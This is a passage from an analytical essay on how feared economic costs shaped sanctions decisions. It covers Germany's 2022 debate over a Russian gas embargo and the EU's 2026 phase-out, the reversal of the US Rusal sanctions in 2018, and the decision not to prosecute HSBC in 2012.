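Industry's engineers thought the true figure was close to zero, and they were often right about their own plants. But an economy can adapt in ways that a single plant can't. If a German factory can't make ammonia without gas, its customers can import ammonia. Time also helps. A glassmaker can't convert a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but one that starts in April may finish before winter. Moritz Schularick, who co-wrote the paper, argued for this reason that if Germany wanted an embargo, it should start one as soon as possible so that firms and households could adjust over the summer (University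 of Bonn, 2022).

The public debate was mostly about shortages cascading through the economy, with less gas leading to less glass, then fewer bottles, then less medicine. Bachmann and colleagues therefore also used a supply-chain model of thirty industries in forty countries, in which firms at each stage could switch to other inputs or to imports.

They had a shortcut for checking the result. If gas is truly irreplaceable, its price will explode when supply falls, and the country will spend a much larger share of its income on it. So the rise in that share reveals how bad the bottleneck is. With *s* as the share and *m* as the quantity of gas imported, the proportional change in national spending is roughly

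*s* × Δlog *m* + ½ × Δ*s* × Δlog *m*.

If Germany's gas imports fall by 30% and the share of its income spent on them quadruples from 1.2% to 4.8%, the economic loss is about 1%. Predictions of a 10% loss implied that Germany would spend an implausibly large share of its income on gas.

The model left out the important effect of higher heating bills on other spending. People buy fewer cars and restaurant meals when those bills rise, and the workers who lose their jobs as a result then spend less too. The paper rounded its largest result, 2.3%, up to 3% to allow for such omissions.

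Others forecast much larger losses. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, put the loss at 5.1%. A union-financed institute estimated 6%, a study for the trade union federation up to 12%, and one for a business association 12.7%. Michael Hüther, who heads an industry-financed institute, warned of 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed. Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of BASF, asked whether Germany wanted to "destroy our entire economy". On television on 27 March, Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that didn't work, and said nobody he knew in business doubted that whole branches of industry would shut down.

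The German government kept buying Russian gas. Jörg Kukies, who ran the economics division in Scholz's office, said in May that nobody could ever determine whether an embargo would cost 2% or 10% of GDP, so the government was taking a pragmatic middle course. Moll and colleagues think the alarming studies had their intended effect of making every estimate look equally uncertain. They point out that ministers sought advice mainly from energy and chemical companies, which had bet heavily on Russian gas and stood to lose most from an embargo. Berlin had accepted reassurances from much the same companies before the war.

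Lobbying is only part of the explanation, because even the independent estimates could have made a cautious minister hesitate. The Bundesbank had no stake in Russian gas, and its figure was still well above the range in *What if?*. Most academic economists who answered a survey that April expected a loss of up to 5%, which would have been a serious recession.

### Russia turns off the gas

Russia then began cutting off the gas itself. On 31 March 2022 Vladimir Putin decreed that buyers must pay for gas in roubles. The decree broke the contracts and risked undermining the financial sanctions, but European officials were reluctant to give companies clear instructions, probably because Europe needed the gas. Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria for refusing to comply. In June it reduced the flow through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to 40% of capacity and later to about 20%, and on 31 August it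 stopped the flow. Explosions wrecked the pipeline on 26 September.

Russia imposed the cut-off Germany had feared a few months later, at a time of its own choosing. Exempting gas from sanctions had kept European money going to Russia but had not secured the deliveries.

From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany had to make up for lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its usual consumption, according to Moll and colleagues. Extra gas from other countries covered 33 percentage points, almost half of it from Norway. Consumption fell by 20%, and the country also put more gas than usual into storage. Germany's new LNG terminals contributed only about 3 points, since the first opened on 17 December. Most of the LNG came through terminals in the Netherlands, Belgium and France.

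Wholesale gas cost less than €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of 2021. The price had almost reached €150 by that December, as Russia withheld supplies before the invasion, and it rose much further in 2022. German industry used 26% less gas than in earlier years, and households used 17% less. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, paper and metals fell by almost 20%, but these make up only about a sixth of industrial production. Output in the rest of industry declined only slightly, without the feared cascade of losses. BASF, which had warned that its huge plant at Ludwigshafen might shut down, said it could keep the site running on half its usual gas. It cut ammonia production there and imported ammonia, including from its own plant in the United States.

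German GDP grew by almost 2% over 2022, shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. The forecasts compared the economy with and without Russian gas, and nobody can observe how it would have done with the gas, so these figures don't test any forecast directly. But a forecast of a 12% loss could have been right only if the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%. Gas rose from about 1% to about 4% of national spending, close to the quadrupling in the example above, and that implies a loss of around 1%.

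In a comment published alongside the study, James Hamilton, an economist known for his work on oil shocks, broadly agrees with it but puts more emphasis on the role of the rest of Europe. Germany's pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, but its net imports fell by only about 2 billion, mostly because it kept gas it had been passing on to its neighbours. The rest of Europe therefore absorbed much of the shock, partly by using less gas. A country that had to adjust alone would have been in the 30% column or worse.

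### Whether an embargo in April would have worked

Germany had five more months of Russian gas than an embargo would have allowed, and used them to fill its stores. Defenders of the government's caution can cite this, but Moll and colleagues used simple arithmetic to show that the stores would have lasted the winter without that gas. Germany received about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas between April and August 2022, and had about 160 terawatt-hours left in storage at the end of the following winter. Without the Russian gas, and with everything else unchanged, it would have had 60, or about a quarter of capacity. The stores would not have run out earlier either, because an April cut-off would have come at the end of the heating season.

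Mild weather explains little of Germany's escape, though it is often cited. The winter of 2022–23 was slightly colder on average than the four before it. Heating degree days measure the need for heating by counting how far and for how long the temperature falls below a set level. After allowing for the warming trend, 2022 had 114 fewer of them than expected, which saved about 18 terawatt-hours of gas, out of total savings of 142. Europe also had bad luck that year. French reactors were out of service, a drought cut hydroelectric output, and a fire closed a large American LNG plant from June until February.

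An April embargo would have left Germany a reserve of 60 terawatt-hours, but the same study estimates that a year as cold as 2021 would have raised consumption by about 61. In such a year, without further savings, Germany would have ended the heating season with no usable gas in storage, and some regions might have run short before then.

People would surely have saved more in that situation, and a further 2% cut in use would have saved about 20 terawatt-hours. Spare supply was also available in October, when European stores were so full that LNG ships had to queue offshore. Germany could therefore probably have withstood an embargo in April, but with less gas to spare than the actual winter suggests, and the government could not have known what the weather would be. It had reason to worry about a shortage in February, but much less reason to predict the collapse of German industry.

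### The bill

GDP understates what the episode cost Germans. When a country pays more for imported fuel, it can produce as much as before and still be poorer. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since 1950, although gas was only one cause of the inflation that reduced them.

The German government set aside up to €200 billion in autumn 2022 to help with higher energy prices, though it drew only part of that. Much of the help came through a "gas price brake", which gave each household a credit for 80% of its past consumption, multiplied by the gap between its current price and 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a household used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and its price jumped from 5 to 25 cents, its annual bill rose from €500 to €2,500, and the credit took off €1,040. Because the credit was based on past consumption, the household still saved the full 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour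 it didn't use, so it had as much reason to turn down the heating as it would have had without the credit. A simple price cap would have weakened that incentive. The subsidy moved the cost from households to taxpayers without removing it, so counting only lost GDP understates the total cost.

The damage to heavy industry may also last. Hamilton notes that German output had barely grown since 2019, so the country's troubles began before the war. But he counts disrupted energy supplies among the causes of its later weakness.

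These costs are real, but all are far smaller than BASF and the chancellor predicted. In terms of the threshold model, Germany's leaders acted on a value of *C* that may have been several times too high. Moll and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion because they are assessing their own forecast, but Hamilton also thinks events proved them largely correct.

### What Europe went on buying

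The European Commission puts Russia's share of EU gas imports at 45% before the war and 12% in 2025. By the Commission's figures, the EU bought about 150 billion cubic metres of Russian gas in 2021, some 80 billion in 2022 and 43 billion in 2023, before purchases rose to 52 billion in 2024. About 20 billion of the 2024 total was LNG, more than before the invasion.

Europe's payments for Russian gas at first fell more slowly than the volumes it bought, because the remaining gas cost much more. In mid-2023 Russia was earning some €200 million a week from gas sales to Europe, or about €10 billion a year. In 2024 it earned €15 billion. Russia could spend this revenue on the war in Ukraine while Europe was helping to fund Ukraine's defence.

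In July 2026, with the first bans already in force, Euronews' *Russian gas imports rise despite EU phase-out* (2026) reported another increase. The LNG was arriving mainly through Spain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, and the pipeline gas was going mainly to Hungary, Slovakia and Greece. The LNG purchases are more surprising, since all four countries have terminals that can receive LNG from other suppliers. Long-term contracts partly explain them, because they commonly oblige the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity even if it takes none. A company that stops buying on principle still owes the money, but a legal ban gives it grounds to stop paying because it can no longer lawfully carry out the contract.

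### A ban with a timetable

The European Union's gas regulation imposes that ban. It entered into force on 3 February 2026 and has applied to new contracts since 18 March. Existing contracts got the wind-down periods in the table above. The preamble justifies each period by how long buyers need to find other gas. Short-term contracts involve small volumes and would soon expire anyway. Holders of long-term LNG contracts have more to replace but can buy anywhere in the world. Pipeline customers, especially in landlocked countries, need the most time.

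To prevent a rush to sign new contracts before the ban began, the regulation protects only contracts signed before 17 June 2025, the day the Commission published its proposal, and doesn't allow buyers to increase the quantities in them. It also presumes that gas arriving through pipelines such as TurkStream, which runs from Russia under the Black Sea to Turkey, is Russian.

There are two ways to delay the ban. A country at risk of missing its storage target can continue long-term pipeline imports for one more month, until the end of October 2027. If a sudden crisis seriously threatens a country's energy supply and leads to a declared emergency, the Commission can suspend the ban there for up to four weeks at a time. It can renew the suspension while the emergency lasts, but the suspension applies only to short-term contracts. This is a narrow exception compared with the open-ended exemption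 for gas in 2022.

For companies that break the rules, each member state must set a maximum fine of at least 3.5% of worldwide annual turnover, €40 million or three times the estimated value of the gas. The maximum for individuals must be at least €2.5 million. Governments have until February 2028 to notify the Commission of these penalties, several months after the last imports are due to end.

Hungary and Slovakia voted against the regulation and asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul it. Slovakia argues that expensive energy would hurt living standards and an industrial sector that produces about 28% of the country's GDP, and that new supply routes would require costly infrastructure, according to Лаврентьева's report for Russian state television, *Словакия пытается оспорить запрет ЕК на импорт газа из РФ* (2026). In November 2026 the court's press service said both cases were still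 open and gave no date for a judgment, according to Life.ru's *Суд ЕС более полугода рассматривает иски против запрета российского газа* (2026).

Pressure to relax the timetable grew that autumn. *Zwei Kläger fordern von Brüssel weiter Gas-Importe aus Russland* (2026) reported in October that Slovakia had asked for longer transition periods. A few days later the Visegrad Group (Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia) called on Brussels to ease the rules for giving up Russian energy (Euronews' *Grupa Wyszehradzka chce złagodzenia sankcji energetycznych* (2026)). As of early December the timetable is unchanged, and the ban on long-term LNG contracts is due to begin on 1 January.

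### Why it took so long

Fear of economic harm clearly explains why Europe kept buying Russian gas in the spring of 2022. Germany's government said openly that it was still buying because it thought stopping would wreck the economy. But by spring 2023 Germany had come through a winter without Russian pipeline gas, its gas storage was about 65% full, and wholesale prices were falling back to their pre-crisis level. If fear had been the only obstacle, a ban on at least Russian LNG should have followed that year.

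Germany, the EU's largest economy, opposed a gas embargo in spring 2022, so Hungary didn't need to use the veto that many people blame for the lack of one. EU sanctions require the agreement of every member state, and Hungary, one of the most dependent, did use its veto that year to obtain the exemption for pipeline oil. The 2026 regulation avoided the veto because the EU passed it as an energy and trade measure, which needs only a qualified majority of member states. The treaty articles it relies on already existed in 2022, but the Commission didn't propose using them for this purpose until June 2025. Hungary and Slovakia argue that the regulation is really a sanction and should have required unanimity. If the court agrees, the veto will have been a more serious obstacle than it now appears.

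In the three years before the Commission proposed its phase-out regulation, the EU had no binding schedule for ending Russian gas imports, and its purchases, which had been falling, rose by about a fifth in 2024. The Commission's description of an orderly exit therefore fits the regulation but not the years before it. The Commission also says that a gradual, well-prepared phase-out would have little effect on prices. Some evidence supports this, since the end of Russian gas deliveries through Ukraine, for which countries had time to prepare, caused no supply crisis.

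So each explanation covers a different part of the delay, and the years from 2023 to 2025 are the hardest to excuse. Dependence had fallen sharply by then, so a ban would have been much cheaper than in 2022 and easier to justify. But the lower cost didn't give anyone a strong reason to start one, and the urgency had fallen too. Importers had contracts to honour, and no government faced empty gas storage that might have forced a decision.

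Hungary's position has since shifted. Its economy minister, István Kapitány, said in Brussels on 3 December 2026 that the country was ready to end Russian gas imports by November 2027, almost exactly the latest date the regulation could allow, according to Euronews' *Hungary says it is ready to ditch Russian gas by November 2027* (2026). He gave no date for oil, and Prime Minister Péter Magyar has promised only to end all use of Russian energy by 2035. Hungary's new government may explain the shift more than the law does, but the government is still planning to take years longer over oil, which the pipeline exemption covers, than over gas, which has a binding EU deadline.

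## Rusal, 2018: sanctions that were withdrawn

The US Treasury underestimated the cost of cutting off Russian aluminium, the opposite of Germany's mistake with Russian gas. On 6 April 2018 it sanctioned seven Russian businessmen, including the billionaire Oleg Deripaska, and twelve of their companies. One of these was Rusal, the largest aluminium producer outside China. Seventeen days later the Treasury began to ease the sanctions, and in January 2019 it lifted those on Rusal.

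Late recognition of Deripaska's government ties can't explain the retreat. In *Treasury Designates Russian Oligarchs, Officials, and Entities* (2018), the U.S. Treasury accused him of acting for a senior member of the Russian government, and it kept him under sanctions after lifting those on his company, Rusal. Officials still held the same view of him, but they had learned what cutting off the company would cost.

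### What the listing forbade

The listing froze any property Rusal had under American jurisdiction and barred Americans from dealing with the company. Foreigners who knowingly helped Rusal with a significant transaction could be sanctioned themselves, a measure known as secondary sanctions.

The sanctions also affected trade outside the United States, because producers sell aluminium mainly for dollars. Most international dollar transfers pass through American banks, which check them against the sanctions list and freeze any that involve a listed company. A Japanese buyer paying a Russian seller could therefore lose its money even if the metal never entered the United States. Spiegelberger (2019), who ran Rusal's international legal practice until the day of the listing, recalls that the company told its customers to stop paying.

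The Treasury had allowed a wind-down period until 5 June, but many firms acted sooner, and the period was little use to a buyer whose bank wouldn't process the payment. The Chicago and London metal exchanges suspended Rusal's brands. Glencore, the Swiss trader that sold much of Rusal's metal, declared force majeure on some contracts, claiming that events beyond its control excused it from delivering. Japan got about 16% of its imported aluminium from Russia, and some of its big trading houses asked Rusal to stop shipping, according to Home in *China, the highly problematic saviour of the global aluminium market?*.

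### Two weeks in April

According to the Treasury, Rusal made 7% of the world's aluminium. Aluminium cost a little under $2,000 a tonne before the sanctions. The table shows how the prices of aluminium and alumina then changed. Alumina is the powder that refineries extract from bauxite ore and smelters turn into aluminium.

| Date in 2018 | Aluminium, $ per tonne | Alumina, $ per tonne |
|---|---|---|
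| 9 April | 2,139 | – |
| 13 April | 2,340 (day's high) | 557 |
| 17 April | over 2,400 | 579 |
| 18 April | 2,537 | 673 |
| 19 April | 2,485 | – |
| 20 April | 2,469 | – |
| 23 April | 2,295 | 704 |
| 24 April | 2,223 (official session) | 708 |

Most of these figures come from the price-reporting firm Fastmarkets. Its aluminium figures are in *LIVE FUTURES REPORT 09/04*, *LIVE FUTURES REPORT 19/04* and *LIVE FUTURES REPORT 23/04*, and its alumina figures are in *Alumina index surges to all-time high* and *Falling aluminium prices curb pace of alumina price gains*. Aluminium peaked at $2,718 during trading on 19 April, about 37% above its level before the sanctions.

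Some of that rise came from speculators who had bet on a falling price and rushed to close those bets by buying contracts. *Rusal sanctions shockwaves slam into aluminium market* (Home, 2018) reports a broker's estimate that such bets fell from about 22% of open contracts in London just before the listing to less than 4% a week later. The shortage of metal was therefore probably less severe than the price suggested.

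The alumina shortage was harder to dismiss. The price of alumina was still climbing on 24 April, after aluminium had begun to fall. The Treasury's sanctions had worsened an existing shortage. In February, a court had ordered Alunorte, a giant Brazilian refinery that supplied around a tenth of the alumina made outside China, to halve its output.

The most exposed plant was Rusal's Aughinish refinery in Ireland. It employed about 600 people and made a third of Europe's alumina, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. To Lift Sanctions From Aluminum Giant Rusal* (2018). The mining company Rio Tinto shipped bauxite to Aughinish and used alumina from the refinery in its own smelters in Iceland and France. On 13 April Rio Tinto said it was declaring force majeure on some of its contracts with Rusal. Without the bauxite, Aughinish would close and Europe would lose two million tonnes of alumina a year.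 The National's *Sanctions on Russia put aluminium supplies on fast-track to collapse* (2018) predicted that smelters in Scotland, France and Iceland would then close.

Nobody in charge saw this coming, partly because Rusal's trade was hard to see from outside. The company made almost as much alumina as it used, but because producers swap cargoes between regions, it also sold more than two million tonnes to other firms in 2017 and bought nearly as much back. Subtracting its purchases from its sales would have suggested that hardly anyone depended on Rusal for alumina, when smelters in several countries did.

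*U.S. Sanctions Relief* (Nephew, 2019) concludes that the Treasury's leaders had not properly considered the consequences of the sanctions, even though their own staff had tried to explain the risks. Richard Nephew had been a senior sanctions official at the State Department, so his criticism doesn't come from a dislike of sanctions.

In terms of the threshold model, the Treasury acted on a value of *C* that was far too low. It corrected the value only when the costs began to appear, and by then allied governments were contacting it.

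### The retreat

European leaders pressed President Trump to ease the sanctions, and the French president was about to visit the White House. The Irish government lobbied heavily in Washington to save Aughinish. On 23 April the Treasury moved the deadline from 5 June to 23 October, promised not to punish foreigners for business that it allowed Americans to do, and offered to lift the sanctions if Deripaska gave up control of Rusal. The Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, cited the "impact on our partners and allies" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *RUSAL Receives Extended General License from OFAC* (2018)). Aluminium fell 7% that day.

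An analyst at the bank ING thought the key provision of the new licence was that buyers with existing contracts could pay into accounts that weren't frozen. Aughinish could stay open, and by 21 May alumina was back at about $558, helped by new supply from China. By the end of July, aluminium had returned to its pre-sanctions price.

The Treasury extended the deadline five more times, to 12 November, 12 December, 7 January, 21 January and 28 January 2019. The first of these extensions was tactical, according to Carnegie Endowment (2018). The previous deadline, 23 October, fell just before the American midterm elections, when another panic would have hurt the administration most, and Rusal's negotiators could have used the timing against it.

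Nephew observes that the sanctions on Rusal had "never been live", since a licence always postponed them. The legal deadline never arrived, but the listing still damaged the company. Rusal lost half its market value on the first Monday after the listing. In November the Japanese manufacturer UACJ dropped Rusal from its suppliers for 2019 because it couldn't be sure what would happen.

### What Deripaska gave up

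Deripaska controlled Rusal through its parent company, En+. The Treasury set out the final terms in a letter to the Senate's majority leader on 19 December (U.S. Treasury (2018)). Deripaska would cut his stake in En+ from about 70% to 44.95% and could vote no more than 35% of its shares. He could name only four of its twelve directors, and half the board would be American or British. He would get no cash for the shares he gave up, and any future dividends would go into a frozen account. En+ and Rusal would certify every month that they were complying, and the Treasury could sanction them again if they broke the terms.

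These restrictions are serious but have gaps. Some of the shares went to VTB, a Russian state bank, in return for debt forgiveness, which Nephew points out can be much the same as payment. Deripaska's family also kept its holding, so the German Marshall Fund's *Deripaska, EN+, and Rusal* calculated that he and his current or recent relatives would still own most of En+, although independent trustees would vote the relatives' shares.

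Spiegelberger's breakdown of the votes shows how much influence Deripaska might still have. He had 35%, Glencore 10.55% and VTB 7.35%, so if the other two sided with him, he would win a shareholder vote with almost 53%. They had promised not to coordinate with him, and he couldn't choose most of the directors, so the risk is remote as long as somebody checks that these terms are followed.

Congress had thirty days to object, but was in holiday recess for much of that time. On 16 January the Senate voted 57 to 42 to block the deal, three votes short of the 60 it needed. The House voted against it by 362 to 53 the next day, but that vote had no legal effect. The licences then in force were due to run out on 21 January, three days after the review period ended. JD Supra's *OFAC Begins Process to Delist Oligarch* noted that this put pressure on legislators, because people would blame Congress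 for any resulting closures if it blocked the deal and the Treasury let the licences lapse. The Treasury removed Rusal, En+ and a related power company from the list on 27 January.

### Did the threat work?

Supporters of the deal had a good case. If the purpose was to separate Deripaska from Rusal, the threat to the company largely succeeded. Deripaska, a businessman close to the Kremlin, had surrendered formal control of one of the world's biggest metal companies, and American officials would now see its board minutes. The sanctions had also hurt him. Forbes estimated that his fortune fell from $6.7 billion to $3.4 billion, according to *Too big to sanction?* (Hudson and Whalen, 2018). *Memo to Congress* (O'Toole and Sultoon, 2019) urged legislators to judge the plan on its technical merits and approve it. O'Toole had advised the director of the Treasury's sanctions office.

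In December the Treasury told Congress that divestment had been the purpose of the sanctions. In April, however, it had justified the listings by citing Russia's occupation of Crimea, its support for the Syrian government and its attempts to subvert Western democracies, and had described Rusal's owner as one of the people who profited from the system behind these actions. Nephew argues that the wider sanctions programme existed to put pressure on the Russian government, which would gain from Rusal's return to normal trade. The Treasury publicly offered divestment as the way out on the same day that it gave the market its reprieve. It may have wanted divestment all along, but it would have had reason to settle for divestment even if it had started with a larger aim.

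The German Marshall Fund describes the negotiations between Deripaska and the Treasury as a game of chicken. Deripaska risked losing his whole stake if he walked away, and the Treasury risked reviving the panic of April and forcing plants in friendly countries to close if it carried out its threat. Neither side could comfortably follow through, and the negotiations ended roughly in a draw.

The Treasury listed GAZ, Deripaska's vehicle manufacturer, on the same day as Rusal. GAZ also proposed changes to its governance and got extra time, but it wasn't among the companies released from sanctions in January. Western industry needed Rusal far more than it needed GAZ's vans, which may explain the difference, though GAZ may simply have offered less.

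Most likely, the threat won a real concession, and dependence on Rusal limited how much the Treasury could demand. The Treasury couldn't hold out for Deripaska's complete exit, let alone a change in Russian policy, because it needed its offer to be accepted.

Other companies could learn from Rusal's case. Spiegelberger expected Russia to merge vulnerable firms with ones that America's allies needed, producing conglomerates that were "too big to sanction". In April 2019, less than three months after its release from sanctions, Rusal announced an investment of up to $200 million in a new aluminium mill in Kentucky, which it would supply from Siberia. The mill made commercial sense, but as Spiegelberger noted, it also meant that any new sanctions would threaten American jobs.

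### The bans of 2024 and 2025

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments at first did not directly sanction Russian aluminium, although the case for cutting it off was stronger than in 2018. They had less room to act because stocks were lower. London Metal Exchange warehouses held about 725,000 tonnes of aluminium, down from 1,286,000 at the beginning of April 2018, according to Fastmarkets' *Lack of direct sanctions against Russian aluminium fails to halt rapid advance* (2022).

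The restrictions came later, in stages. In April 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian aluminium, as Britain had already done, and the two countries stopped the London and Chicago exchanges from accepting newly produced Russian metal. In February 2025, long after it had restricted Russian coal and oil, the EU banned imports of Russian primary aluminium but let buyers import up to 275,000 tonnes over the following year.

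These bans cost less because buyers had been replacing Russian aluminium. A 200% American tariff, in force since March 2023, had already driven most of it out of the United States, so the import ban cut off very little supply. Many European buyers had also switched suppliers after the invasion.

Substitution is only part of the explanation. The later bans were also much milder than the 2018 listing, which threatened to make Rusal's metal unusable almost anywhere people paid in dollars. The bans closed particular markets but let Rusal sell elsewhere, especially in China, so its metal stayed on the world market. When China buys Russian aluminium, it needs less from other producers, who can then sell more to Europe.

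The EU's quota also resembles a remedy that Spiegelberger had proposed in 2019. He wanted governments to announce sanctions on a major company well in advance, so that its foreign customers could find other supplies before the sanctions began. Although he was a former Rusal lawyer, he wanted the delay to make sanctions hurt the company more, since a government that had protected its allies first would have less reason to back down. The EU's ban also gave buyers time to adjust, but it applied to the metal and not to Rusal itself, and it did not cover the alumina from Aughinish.

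## HSBC, 2012: a bank judged too important to prosecute

The Treasury sanctioned Rusal before it understood the economic damage this would cause. Six years earlier, American prosecutors had a strong case against HSBC, a British bank with branches around the world, but held back because they worried about such damage. On 11 December 2012 HSBC admitted breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions, and the Justice Department agreed to suspend the charges for five years and then drop them if the bank kept its promises. Since HSBC had admitted the offences, doubt about its guilt can't explain the leniency.

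### What HSBC admitted

Drug traffickers, including Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through HSBC's American bank, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. Some deposited hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash at HSBC Mexico every day. The American bank gave Mexico its lowest risk rating and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico. The drug money that prosecutors could identify was just over 0.1% of that sum.

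From the mid-1990s until 2006, HSBC also passed about $660 million through American banks for customers in Cuba, Iran, Libya, Sudan and Burma, all under US sanctions. Staff deleted names from payment messages so that the banks' filters wouldn't catch the payments, and some messages carried notes such as "do not mention Iran". In 2003 the group's head of compliance acknowledged that the practice could be grounds for action against HSBC, but the bank's affiliates got permission to continue for three more years.

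Under the deferred prosecution agreement, HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion, which equals the drug money plus a $375 million settlement over sanctions. It paid another $665 million in civil penalties, for a total of about $1.92 billion. It accepted an outside monitor and stricter controls across its worldwide business. By then it had replaced almost all its senior management and taken back bonuses from its most senior compliance officers. Prosecutors filed four felony charges but left them pending, and they charged no individuals.

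### Why a conviction threatened the bank's licence

A national bank in the United States needs a charter from the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator. Under the U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter*, if such a bank is convicted of money laundering, the Comptroller must give notice that it intends to terminate the charter and must schedule a hearing. If the conviction is under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to watch for and report suspicious money, the Comptroller may choose whether to start that process. Before terminating a charter, the Comptroller must consider how much senior executives knew, whether the bank has since improved its controls, and whether local people would be left without adequate banking. Congress therefore allowed the Comptroller to count local dependence on a bank as a reason to spare it.

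The guilty plea prosecutors had in mind for HSBC covered only the Bank Secrecy Act, so the bank would have lost its charter only if the Comptroller had chosen to hold a hearing and then decided against it. But HSBC's customers and trading partners might have left before any decision, because a firm that relies on a bank to move its dollars has good reason to leave as soon as the charter is in doubt. Many of Rusal's customers similarly stopped buying long before the legal deadline.

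### The recommendation and the warnings

The fullest account of the decision comes from internal Treasury emails that House Financial Services Committee Republican staff published in *Too Big to Jail* (2016). The emails show that the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended asking HSBC to plead guilty. The section's head, Jennifer Shasky, told other agencies on a call on 4 September 2012 that the department was considering this. Officials from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank regulator, were also on the call. A Treasury official described her announcement as a "bombshell".

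Six days later George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and copied the Treasury secretary. He warned that prosecuting such an important bank could spread financial trouble and have very serious implications for stability, particularly in Europe and Asia. He also suggested that American authorities were demanding more from British banks than from their own.

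In a call on 11 September, the FSA told the American agencies that HSBC was the second most systemically important bank in the world, and that even a threat to its charter could cause a global financial disaster. According to a Treasury lawyer's note of the call, the British officials wanted the agencies to coordinate any guilty plea and prepare contingency plans beforehand, but did not argue specifically against a prosecution.

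Prosecutors then stayed away from the weekly calls while their superiors deliberated. On 7 November Eric Holder, the attorney general, joined a meeting with HSBC executives in Washington and offered them a deferred prosecution agreement. The offer was supposedly "take-it-or-leave-it", and Holder wanted it ready to announce within a week. HSBC bargained for about a month, probably because it felt safe doing so once a guilty plea had been ruled out. Under the first draft, an executive with a failing compliance score would lose the entire bonus for that year, whereas the final text stated only that a senior executive could lose it.

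The Republican staff had a political interest in embarrassing a Democratic administration, and the committee never formally adopted their report. The Justice Department refused to hand over its records, so the emails are better evidence of the order of events than of Holder's reasons. But his deputy for criminal cases, Lanny Breuer, gave much the same reason in public. In remarks quoted in The Regulatory Review's *(Not) Prosecuting Financial Crimes* (2016), he said the department's goal was "not to cause a systemic effect on the economy" or to cost thousands of people their jobs.

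Officials feared damage that nobody had estimated. The Justice Department asked the Treasury how a criminal case would affect the financial system, and David Cohen, a Treasury under secretary, later testified that the Treasury could not offer "any meaningful assessment". Prosecutors therefore relied heavily on warnings from the British government and its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), both of which had reason to protect a British bank. Daniel Tarullo, a Federal Reserve governor, thought the FSA was taking a "light touch approach at industry's request", according to a briefing for the Treasury secretary. German ministers made a similar mistake when they relied on gas companies for advice about an embargo.

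An interested party can still be right. The collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 had shown how quickly one bank's failure could damage others, and a careful official might have declined to risk prosecuting HSBC even without a letter from London. But the Justice Department had no figure for *C* in the threshold model, only a description of the worst case.

### "Too big to jail"

On 6 March 2013, Holder told a Senate committee that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because of warnings that criminal charges would hurt the national economy and "perhaps even the world economy". He thought this made more appropriate outcomes harder to reach.

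After an outcry, he told a House committee on 15 May that people had misconstrued his remarks. He said that banks were "not too big to jail" and that the department would bring any case it could prove beyond a reasonable doubt. He still counted harm to innocent people among the factors prosecutors must consider. The two statements are compatible if economic harm is one of several considerations. But HSBC had already accepted responsibility for its crimes, so lack of proof does not explain well why the bank was spared a conviction.

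Critics called the bank "too big to jail". Senator Chuck Grassley complained that HSBC had bought its employees a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for $1.92 billion. Fear for the economy explains why HSBC avoided a conviction, but probably not why its managers did, since putting a few of them on trial would not have threatened the bank's charter or anyone's deposits. Such leniency was common. In *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions* (2016), the law professor Brandon Garrett examined 66 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with financial institutions from 2001 to 2014, and found that prosecutors had charged individuals in only 23 of the cases. It can be hard to prove what one person in a large organisation knew, which may partly explain why they didn't charge more.

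### Arthur Andersen and the corporate death penalty

Prosecutors had already seen a criminal case destroy a large firm. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001. Prosecutors charged Andersen in March 2002 with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. A jury convicted it that June, and by August the firm had shut down in the United States, where it had employed 28,000 people. In 2005, too late to save the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict with almost no proof of a guilty mind, as the Cato Institute recounts.

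Auditors are unusually vulnerable to this. Their clients pay for a signature that investors will trust, and Andersen's clients began to leave well before the verdict. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* describes how defence lawyers used the firm's fate to warn that charging a company would put thousands of innocent people out of work. Prosecutors increasingly settled for deferred prosecution agreements.

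Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, checked whether convictions destroy companies. He used Garrett's database to find publicly traded companies convicted in American courts between 2001 and 2010. There were 51, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, which summarised a draft of the study. Of these, 36 were still trading on the same stock exchange under the same name, and 11 had merged or found a buyer in favourable circumstances. Four had failed, but Markoff found that none of these failures could reasonably be attributed to the conviction.

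This is good evidence against a general rule that conviction destroys companies, but weaker evidence about HSBC. Prosecutors choose which companies to charge, and they may have offered deferred agreements to the ones that looked most fragile. The sample can't have included many banks either, since Garrett found only four bank convictions between 2001 and 2012. Even without those problems, 51 cases can't rule out a small risk. If each conviction had a 5% chance of destroying the company, there would still be about a 7% chance that all 51 survived. That risk may be acceptable for an ordinary manufacturer, but it is alarming for a bank whose collapse could bring down others.

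Markoff proposed that prosecutors use deferred agreements only when a conviction would threaten a company's core business. HSBC arguably qualified for this exception, because its American bank couldn't operate without a charter. His study is therefore a stronger criticism of the habit of deferring prosecutions than of the HSBC decision.

### Banks that pleaded guilty and survived

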